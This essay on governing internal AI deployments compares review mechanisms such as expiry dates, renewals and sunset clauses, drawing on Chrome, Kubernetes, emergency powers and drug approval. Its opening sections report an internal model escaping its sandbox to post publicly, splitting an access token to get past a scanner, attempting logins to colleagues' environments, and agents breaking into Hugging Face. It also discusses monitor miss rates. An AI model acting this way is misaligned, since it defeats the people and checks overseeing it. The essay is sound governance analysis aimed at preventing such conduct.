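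Withdrawing a model gets harder as it does more of the company's work, because pausing it also stops the teams that depend on it. Pausing the model also doesn't undo anything it has already done outside the company. If the model stays internal for months, staff will give it new tools and harder tasks, until the tests from its first week no longer match how it is used.

### The internal deployment that OpenAI paused

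Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was allowing staff limited, monitored use of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company's earlier evaluations had missed.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. Contest entrants are instructed to post results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its result. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other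 participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces that the program put back together when it ran. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a sequence because each step may look acceptable.

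OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It built a monitor that checks the whole session for attempts to get around a limit, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The misses included an attempt to log in to colleagues' computing environments without a good reason, and a command that would have tried to stop every process the model could stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

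OpenAI published no figures for the replay, so it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is. The model doesn't always repeat its behaviour, and a replay in which it behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor would catch a bad action. Even if the model had made 20 serious attempts and the monitor had caught them all, the 95% upper bound on the monitor's miss rate would still be 14%.

OpenAI then restored limited access under continued monitoring. By 20 July, after several weeks of this access, the company had observed no serious circumvention. That record covers only staff use, not the evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face during the same weeks.

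The restoration comes closer to a fresh decision than most of the cases on record, because OpenAI stopped the use, gathered evidence about the failures and kept access limited afterwards. But its account doesn't give the dates of the pause, the number of users, a pass mark for the replay or who approved the return. One condition also looks weak. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it was a false alarm, even though the user wants the work finished. Someone else should decide when the alert is about credentials or outside access.

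In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause and the disclosure, but did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to escape their limits. This is a good reason to treat the restored access as provisional too, and to end it when the model changes.

### What company frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its safeguard requirements on how dangerous a model could be. A model at the High level, which makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level, which creates an unprecedented kind of threat, needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

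The safeguards required for internal use also depend on the kind of danger. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define by a number of users or tasks. A model rated High for biology does not need protection against misuse until external deployment, although its files need strong security earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, welcomed the attention to internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

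OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was developing. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios described this as slowing development in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

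That was less than a full halt. In OpenAI's defence, it had begun to specify the controls, and failing to rule out a level is different from finding that a model has reached it. But in 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI therefore worked out many of the controls when the model already existed. Still, the rule made the company decide something before release, which a rule covering only external deployment would not have done.

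OpenAI has since described a further checkpoint in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During internal deployment it can reach the internet, Slack, and OpenAI's source code and infrastructure, which the company considers a major change in risk. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI first tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how it behaves in replays of past coding sessions. It also uses the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public product, and generally requires employees using Codex to turn on Auto-review.

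This covers when staff first get the model, but there is no separate stage between a trial by a few dozen employees and use across the whole company. A model could therefore spread widely without reaching the next planned review.

Anthropic makes more use of regular reporting. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In the August report, it disclosed that the internal agent had deleted jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic also held its first 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A review of that length is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but not a fault that appears only in sessions lasting several days. Holding one review also doesn't create a rule that later models must go through the same process.

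Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, relies on capability thresholds. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research. These reviews examine a structured argument that the risks are acceptable.

| Company | What triggers a check on internal use | What may slip through |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The move from research to staff use; High cyber ability at large scale; the Critical level | Growth in use after staff have the model |
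| Anthropic | A regular risk report; a 24-hour review for one model | A fault that takes longer than a day to appear |
| Google DeepMind | Large-scale use of a model at an AI research threshold | Heavy use of a model just below the threshold |

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving employees access doesn't count, nor does giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore use a new model internally without publishing the transparency report that the Act requires at deployment.

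The Act deals with internal use separately. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe:

- how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
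- how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

The Act doesn't define "extensively", so each developer can choose when the duty to review begins. The Act also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent could break into several companies without coming near either threshold.

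OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this Act and with EU rules, covers models deployed externally and, for risks from circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally." The Act is broader, because it gives circumvention as one example of the risks from internal use. OpenAI describes its practices across this framework and an older one, which may cover the other risks. The newer framework usefully requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Any such condition could serve as an end condition for internal use.

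California has also sued OpenAI over its internal testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws. EconoTimes reported that the suit concerns at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

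### The EU's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly through their providers' decision to place them on the EU market. Several provisions leave room for unreleased models:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not get this exclusion.
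- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act but is not itself a rule, addresses a provider's use of its own model. The model obligations should not apply if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights.

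These exemptions fit a model that a laboratory only studies, but heavy internal use makes them harder to apply. If the same model also writes code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, "solely for research" no longer describes it, and its work may be essential to a product. The Act doesn't specify how much internal work it takes to reach that point.

### Whether the Hugging Face model was covered

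OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's reporting rules might therefore not cover the model. On a plain reading of Article 2(8), evaluating an unreleased model is testing before market release.

There are also arguments against applying the exemption. GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part in the evaluation, and the exemption is harder to claim for any model that was already on the EU market. The Act also requires providers of the most capable marketed models to assess systemic risks from "development", as well as from sale and use. The exception for real-world testing seems to be of limited help to regulators, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data and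 check that the system complies. An agent that escapes from a closed test doesn't obviously fit that definition, even though the computers it attacks are real.

The strongest case that the Act applies seems to depend on which model did what, and on whether that model was on the market at the time. The evidence about the research model alone favours the exemption. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach in October.

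The European Commission has nevertheless started to use its powers. Its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of that report, added that the office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

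By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Opening an investigation would not establish that the Act covers the research model, but a decision could show other developers how far the exemption extends. Until then, it would be unwise to rely on the widest reading of the exemption.

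### When to review internal use as a deployment

A company can set its own limit without waiting for the law. Suppose it gives an unreleased coding model to 12 researchers, and each of them keeps five agents working ten hours a day. The group uses 600 agent-hours a day, so a limit of 2,000 agent-hours would require a review on the fourth day, while a limit of 50 users might never require one. The numbers in this procedure are starting points that each company should adjust to its own risks.

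1. **Set the limit before anyone gets access.** The company reviews internal use after 30 days, 50 users or 2,000 agent-hours, or before the model first gets permission to change a live system, whichever comes first.
2. **Record who and what has access.** The list should include every person, agent and automated job, with its purpose, its credentials and the person who approved it. A script that calls the model every night belongs on the list even if its author has left the company.
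3. **Review the model as if customers were about to get it.** Reviewers should test it with the tools and permissions that staff actually use, including some sessions as long as the longest real ones. They should read the monitor's alerts and write up the results as a draft system card. The person who approves continued use should not need the model for their own deadline.
4. **Return the model to isolation if nobody decides.** If the limit arrives without an approval, staff lose access outside the research environment. Each team should keep an older, approved model ready, so that it can go on working.
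5. **Repeat the review when the tasks change.** An approval to write software tests should not cover editing the company's monitoring code, handling customer data or training the next model. The company should also repeat the review when use grows tenfold, even if the tasks stay the same.

After a pause, the approver should set the conditions for restoring access before seeing the new results. In a case like OpenAI's, the monitor might have to stop every attempt in 60 replays where the model tries something serious. That would put the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate at about 5%. If the model tries something serious in only half of the replays, the company needs to run about 120 to get those 60.

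### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers have good reason to worry about heavier checks, because they need early access to a new model to find its faults. In the deployment that OpenAI paused, use by staff revealed behaviour that the evaluations had missed. If OpenAI had kept the model from everyone until it passed every test, it might have found these failures later, perhaps after customers had the model.

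The checks also use time and computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting to move to safer environments. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, so a team with a fixed supply can do about 17% less work with monitored models.

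Safety projects also had to wait, but OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Other companies could do the same, and could also match the checks to the access each project needs. A researcher who studies a model in a sealed environment, without credentials for live systems, needs a monitor and an entry in the access record. The full review can wait until the model leaves that environment or reaches the usage limit.

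Reviewers should have a deadline as well, perhaps two working days for a small safety project. If they miss it, the request should go to a named senior manager rather than be approved automatically. The company can then count how many days reviews delay safety projects and how many faults they find. At OpenAI, part of the delay came from rebuilding research environments while work waited. A company that builds secure environments before a new model is ready can spare its safety researchers much of that wait.

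## Choosing a review that forces a decision

A company can limit the internal use of a model to 30 days or 2,000 agent-hours, but the kind of review determines what happens when the limit is reached. A review can end the arrangement unless somebody renews it, or let it continue unless somebody objects. Renewal may take one signature or months of new tests, and the person who decides may be the one who benefits. Browser makers, lawmakers and drug regulators have used several combinations of these rules for long enough that there is a record of how they worked.

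### Chrome's expiring experiments

Browser makers used to let websites try unfinished features under specially prefixed names. Websites came to rely on the popular features, and the makers could no longer change them. "If they were successful, then they were locked in," Rick Byers, a technical lead on Google's Chrome browser, recalls in Igalia's 2026 interview *Eric and Brian talk to Google's Johnny Stenback and Rick Byers*.

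Chrome now uses origin trials. A developer registers a website for a token, acknowledges that the feature is experimental and won't always be available, and puts the token in the site's pages. The feature then works for the site's visitors until the token expires. Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial* explains that each trial has an end date partly because teams should not use trials to release features early.

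According to Chromium's *Launching Features*, a first trial may run for six releases of the browser, or about 24 weeks at four weeks a release. Each extension adds at most three releases. To get one, the team must show substantial progress on all of the following:

- a draft specification
- a review by the web's technical architecture group
- requests for other browser makers' opinions
- outreach to the people who write web standards
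- tests

Another extension requires further progress. One of the project's designated approvers can grant an extension, but three must agree before the feature becomes a standard part of the browser.

Chrome also switches an experimental feature off everywhere if more than 0.5% of all page loads use it, according to Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*. Teams can ask for a higher cap when an experiment needs a larger sample. Van Cleve (2020), in *Trust Token API / fallback nonstandard origin trial plan*, requested a 5% cap for a privacy feature, arguing that it was less useful than what sites already had and that they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

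Byers estimates that Chrome has run about 450 trials. Neither Byers nor Johnny Stenback, whose team runs the programme, knew of one that had forced Chrome to keep a feature it wanted to change. That is a much better record than the prefixes had, but both work on Chrome, and neither had figures for how many trials ended in a launch or a withdrawal. Chrome also uses trials to keep old features working for sites that still need them. These trials have no usage cap, and Stenback says some have lasted many years. Expiry seems to work much better before people depend on a feature than afterwards.

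The rules for Chrome's trials themselves include a provisional decision. Chrome used to switch a feature off between the end of its trial and its launch, so sites had to work without it. Harrelson (2022) announced in April 2022 that the approvers had dropped this break and would re-evaluate the change after 12 months. Chromium still describes trials as "gapless" and doesn't mention a re-evaluation. It may have taken place, but the accurate entry for who decided is "unknown".

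### An AI feature leaves its trial

Chrome's Prompt API lets a website send requests to a language model on the user's own computer. Its trial began in August 2025 with Chrome 139 and was due to end with Chrome 144. On 3 December, Bogadi (2025) asked on behalf of the Chrome team to extend the trial by three releases. The request, *Intent to Extend Experiment : Prompt API*, gave no information in the field for the experiment's goals. An approver from Shopify asked what progress the team had made. Bogadi listed some progress on 15 December, and the approver agreed to the extension a little over an hour later.

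On 1 April 2026, Bogadi asked in *Intent to Ship* (2026) to launch the API on the open web. The request had its three approvals within a week, though the approvers asked questions. Byers, for example, asked about 14 open issues from an outside review, and approved after the team showed it had fixed the three that could have blocked the launch.

On 30 April Alex Russell, of Microsoft's Edge browser team, apologised for missing the approvals and proposed returning to the trial. Russell doubted that websites built around one company's model would work with another's, and saw little public evidence that developers wanted the API. Byers replied that the release was already reaching users and that Chrome generally reserved its emergency switch for serious harm. The API launched in Chrome 148 on 5 May, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). Microsoft decided to keep it off in Edge for now.

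The end date forced a decision, but the extension ran through Chrome 147, so the API was never turned off. After the launch, it would stay unless someone acted to remove it. On 22 May the approvers asked the team for a public set of tests to compare browsers' models, and asked whether it would accept changes that broke existing websites. They could have required both before the launch, when refusing was easier.

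The evidence of developers' support was also thin. The team had rated their opinion "strongly positive", but Ott, a blogger, objected that the satisfaction scores came from Google's survey of its own trial participants, and that a public request for developers' views had drawn two replies in seven months. Byers later told Igalia that it had been a mistake to approve the launch on a vague statement about partners' support.

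### Kubernetes' limit on beta versions

Kubernetes, whose feature switches often lasted two years or more, also had interfaces that stayed in beta for years. Other programs use these interfaces to give it instructions. Ingress, which directs outside traffic, had been in beta since 2015. Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020) attributes the delays to beta interfaces being on by default, which meant that companies that wanted one could already use it and had little reason to finish it. Kubernetes' *KEP-1635* (2019), the proposal for a new rule, says that "a single actor" had been cleaning up after much of the project.

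Under a Kubernetes rule that took effect with version 1.19 in August 2020, developers have about nine months to make a beta interface stable or publish a new beta version. If they do neither, the project announces that the interface will be removed, and about nine months later the software automatically stops serving it. The rule is meant to keep people from coming to rely on unstable versions in production, where removing them would cause disruption.

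The rule applied to nine existing interfaces. Eight became stable by version 1.21, in April 2021. The ninth, a security control called PodSecurityPolicy, never became stable, and the project removed it in August 2022. The project therefore decided on all nine within two years. The rule was not the only cause, because four of the eight, including Ingress, became stable in version 1.19 itself, so work on them had begun earlier.

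A new beta version restarts the time limit, so an interface can still spend years in beta. The interface that shares out requests when the system is overloaded went through three beta versions between December 2020 and December 2023 before it became stable. But each renewal required developers to publish a new version and users to update their files.

The 2020 rule applied only to beta interfaces of this kind, so feature switches had no such deadline. Kubernetes says it has since changed the default too, so new beta interfaces stay off until an administrator enables them. That slows the growth of dependence, but it also means fewer people try them.

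### Emergencies renewed by signature

A US president who declares a national emergency gains special powers, such as freezing foreign assets. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one from the banking crisis of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, lists the act's three main safeguards: an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, Congress can vote to end it at any time, and Congress must consider ending it every six months.

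Presidents declared 65 emergencies between November 1979 and May 2020, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. In June 2026, 30 of them were still in force through yearly renewals. Of those, 12 were more than 20 years old, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The count of 30 excludes the 2019 border emergency, which ended in 2021 and which the president reinstated in 2025.

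Presidents ended most of the others. Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023. At most four appear to have ended because nobody renewed them, and a new declaration had already replaced one of those. Another emergency, concerning Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president renewed it late, but it is still in force.

Renewing a national emergency takes only a short notice. The 2024 notice for the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives as its reason that "the terrorist threat continues". It contains no assessment of whether the government still needs each of the emergency powers.

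Section 202 of the Act requires the six-monthly review, as The Washington Times (2023) noted. At two reviews a year for each emergency on the Brennan Center's list, more than 1,000 were due by early 2019. Congress did not vote on ending any emergency until February of that year, when the House of Representatives voted to end the one at the border. The Senate agreed, the president vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such provisions invalid in 1983.

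The number of declared emergencies in force grew from 34 in October 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) to 41 in June 2023. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a higher figure. Some lawmakers want to change what happens when Congress does nothing. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2025 would limit a declaration to 20 days on which Congress sits, and the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (Roy, 2026) would require Congress's approval.

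### Drugs approved before the proof

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that makes a benefit likely but does not prove it. Under this accelerated approval, the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial is late, the drug normally stays on sale, so the company can profit from the delay.

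In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, public insurance programmes spent an estimated $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Most cancer drugs given accelerated approval eventually get a decision. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approvals that were more than five years old. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or better, so the FDA made at least nine permanent without such proof.

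Even a failed trial did not end an approval quickly. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. Results from a large trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer contested this, and the approval ended in April 2023.

A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. It also makes companies report their progress about every six months and simplifies the procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA first used the new procedure on the cancer drug Pepaxto. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision seven months later, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so it had less to defend.

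Starting the trial early may matter more than speeding up the withdrawal process. *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* (Fashoyin-Aje et al., 2022) found that, among cancer approvals that were eventually withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Part of the gap may exist because companies start trials earlier for drugs that are easier to test. A better test of the 2022 law will be the share of overdue trials among drugs approved since it passed.

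### Laws with an end date

A sunset clause is an end date written into a law. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within a few years. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, found that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its law, and a permanent commission with its own staff carries out the reviews. By the commission's count, Texas has abolished roughly 90 agencies, though it moved the work of more than half of them elsewhere.

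Single measures with sunset clauses have often become permanent. Of the 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress soon made 14 permanent. One of the two that stayed temporary was section 215, which the government was secretly using to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section before a leak exposed the collection in 2013. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection. The end date alone had not stopped the collection, but it meant that Congress had to vote once the facts were public.

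The US tax credit for research began in 1981 as a temporary measure. Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, often letting it lapse and then renewing it retroactively. If everyone expects a retroactive renewal, the expiry date hardly matters. Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, argues that end dates in tax law benefit lobbyists and politicians, because each one is a new occasion to ask for favours and donations.

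### Reviews after an incident

An organisation can also wait for something to go wrong. This has produced real changes, since the reforms at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all followed incidents in 2026. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) similarly found that organisations that launch rockets improved more after failures than after successes.

The obvious drawback is that harm has to happen before the review starts. Suppose an arrangement does harm once in 1,000 uses, and people notice one harmful case in five. On average, it will run for 5,000 uses and do harm five times before anyone reviews it.

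People also tend to learn too little from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, some of them from NASA, rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as the manager of one that had gone well. An incident review can also be too narrow. Tesla's 2023 recall corrected the software's faults but left the beta open to every buyer.

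### Who chooses the reviewer

The best evidence on independent reviewers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors under the usual system, and the factories cut their pollution.

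The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. It does suggest that hiring an outsider isn't enough, because the ordinary auditors were outsiders too. An AI company could have a separate office choose and pay the reviewer of an exemption, and have someone else recheck a few of the reviews.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose each review renews an arrangement with the same probability *r*, whatever happened at earlier reviews. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability *r*, and the third with probability *r*². The expected number of terms is therefore 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

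| Chance of renewal | Expected number of terms | Expected life with 90-day terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 180 days |
| 0.8 | 5 | 450 days |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | 100 | 24.6 years |

Tougher reviews shorten the life of an arrangement more reliably than more frequent ones. Cutting the chance of renewal, *r*, from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the expected life without adding any reviews. Halving the term has the same effect only if *r* doesn't change, and busy reviewers may start approving renewals with less scrutiny. With 30-day terms and an *r* of 0.95, an arrangement lasts 600 days on average, compared with 450 days for 90-day terms and an *r* of 0.8.

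The 65 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list were in force for a combined 805 years or so, and 35 of them have ended. That is about 4% a year, so *r* is roughly 0.96 and the formula gives an expected life of about 23 years. But this *r* is only an average, because the emergencies ended at about 7.5% a year in their first five years and at less than 3% a year after that. The short-lived ones had dropped out, and the rest may have become harder to end.

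Assuming a constant *r* is too pessimistic if evidence builds up and settles the question, or if each extension requires more progress than the last, as in Chrome's trials. It is too optimistic if users grow more dependent with every term. The reviews also aren't independent if one decision covers many cases. In May 2003 a single presidential order ended three emergencies over the former Yugoslavia, and in 2015 one memo from the US personnel agency extended dozens of expired authorisations.

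An organisation can calculate *r* from its own records. If 40 exemptions came up for review last year and 38 got another term, *r* is 0.95. Separate figures for first, second and third renewals are useful because a rise from one to the next suggests that reviews are becoming routine.

### Does shutting off by default work best?

| Review | If nobody acts | What renewal takes | Who decides | Result |
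|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin trials | Feature goes off | Progress in five areas | One approver; three for a launch | About 450 trials; no known case of lock-in |
| Kubernetes' beta limit | Interface goes off | A new version | The project's developers | Of nine interfaces, eight stable and one removed |
| Emergencies, yearly renewal | Emergency ends | A short notice | The president who holds the powers | 30 of 65 still in force |
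| Emergencies, six-monthly review | Emergency continues | Nothing | Congress | No vote before 2019; one ended by Congress |
| Accelerated drug approval | Drug stays on sale | A confirmatory trial, often late | The FDA | Of 46 older cancer approvals, 29 confirmed, ten withdrawn and seven undecided |

Presidential emergencies end by default, just as Chrome's trials do, yet many have lasted for decades, so the table doesn't support a simple yes.

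Extending the formula helps to explain this. Let *a* be the chance that anyone carries out the review. If an arrangement continues by default, its chance of another term is 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). If it ends by default, the chance is *a* × *r*. Suppose half of all arrangements deserve renewal (*r* = 0.5), but only one review in ten takes place (*a* = 0.1). With 90-day terms, an arrangement then lasts an average of 4.9 years if it continues by default and 95 days if it ends by default.

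If every review takes place, *a* is 1 and both defaults give the same 180 days. Presidents hardly ever forget a renewal, so the yearly expiry makes little difference and the outcome depends mostly on the high *r*. Shutting off by default therefore works well against neglect but does little when the decision-maker always says yes. That problem calls for a different decision-maker or a renewal that requires new evidence.

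The arrangement that lasts 95 days has its own fault, which is that nine out of ten useful arrangements end at the first deadline because nobody reviewed them. In practice, an owner who loses something useful usually asks for a review, which raises *a*. This works if the owner feels the loss, as when an airline can't fly an aircraft with an overdue repair, but less well if the loss falls on users who have no say.

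These comparisons are rough. Nobody assigned the mechanisms at random, and a browser feature has fewer powerful defenders than a set of sanctions.

### Three objections

A sudden shut-off can do harm. If an agent's access to a hospital's booking system expires on a Friday night, patients may suffer before anyone can review it. Kubernetes reduces this risk by waiting about nine months between announcing a removal and carrying it out. A company can also make the expiry partial, so that the agent can still read the bookings but not change them. If the exemption suspended a safeguard, though, the safeguard should return in full on the end date, because a grace period would itself be an unreviewed extension.

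Extensions can also become routine, as they did for the research tax credit, which was extended 16 times. Raising the standard each time helps only if the approver applies it. For the Prompt API, a short list of activities was enough to get an extension. A stricter system would have the team state at the start what it would have to show to get an extension, and would send a second request to someone who hadn't approved the first. It would also limit the number of extensions, so that the last one ends in confirmation or withdrawal.

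The hardest objection to answer is that strict temporary stages encourage people to skip them. Origin trials are optional, so a Chrome team can go straight to a launch. An AI company can call a product generally available from its first day, and an engineer can ask for a standing permission to avoid monthly renewals. Chrome addresses this by requiring three approvals for a launch but only one for a trial, which keeps the trial attractive as long as the launch review is demanding. A company can check whether its own rules drive people away from trials by tracking the share of permanent permissions that began as trials. If that share falls after the company tightens its trial rules, people are probably skipping the trials.

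### Matching the review to the risk

The choice of review depends mainly on how much harm the arrangement could do and how hard it would be to undo. Users' dependence adds to that difficulty, since even a harmless feature can be very hard to remove once a million people use it.

| Possible harm | Undoing it | Suitable review | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Easy | Automatic end date; the owner may renew once, after which someone else decides | Analogy with aircraft repairs |
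| Small | Hard once many people depend on it | Automatic end date, a cap on use, and new evidence for each extension | Mostly analogy with Chrome and Kubernetes; the Prompt API is one AI case |
| Serious | Easy, by restoring a safeguard | Safeguard returns on the end date or when the model changes; approver from outside the team | AI evidence for the problem, from the UK institute's open internet connection; analogy for the remedy |
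| Serious | Slow or impossible | Work stops if staff can't quickly rule out a severe alert; a separate person approves the restart | AI company evidence, from OpenAI's rules since August 2026, with a short record |
| Serious, but stopping also does harm | Slow | Evidence-gathering under way before approval, a fixed deadline, and a restricted version if it passes | Analogy with accelerated drug approval |
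| Any | Any | An extra review after each incident or near miss, alongside the scheduled one | AI evidence, from the changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute in 2026 |

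## Confirming or withdrawing what people depend on

When a review forces a decision, the reviewer can confirm the arrangement, narrow it, replace it or withdraw it. Once people rely on the arrangement, withdrawal is the hardest option. OpenAI withdrew several models and previews in 2025 and 2026, one of them so abruptly that users' protests made the company bring it back within days.

### Four possible decisions

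Confirming an arrangement makes sense when it has passed the test set for it at the start, on evidence that covers everything it allows. If the evidence covers only part of it, the reviewer should narrow the arrangement to that part. Replacing it makes sense when something else now meets the need better, which was Anthropic's argument for making auto mode the default. Withdrawing it makes sense when nobody needs it any more or it does more harm than good. If the evidence is too limited to choose, the expiry rule applies and the owner can ask for a new trial.

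Take the software company that let a coding agent write to five repositories for a month without prior approval. Suppose colleagues checked 1,620 runs, found no harmful action, and caught every error that the company had planted to test them. Of these runs, 1,530 were in three similar repositories for internal tools and 90 were in two for the customer website. By the rule of three, the first group supports a claim of fewer than one harmful run in 510, which meets the company's target of one in 500. The second supports only one in 30. The total passes, but approving all five repositories would extend the permission to work that the trial hardly tested. The company should therefore confirm a narrower permission, with a record like this:

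| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule changed | "A person must approve every change before the agent writes it to a shared repository." |
| Test set before the start | 1,500 comparable runs checked, with no harmful action |
| Evidence | 1,530 clean runs on internal tools; 90 on the website |
| Changes during the trial | None to the model or its tools |
| Objections | One checker points out that no run moved data between databases |
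| Decision | Checking afterwards becomes the rule for the three internal repositories, except for database moves; prior approval stays for the website |
| Decided by | The head of security, on 2 April |
| Owner from now on | The head of developer tools |
| What would reopen it | A harmful action, a new model or tool, or a new kind of work |

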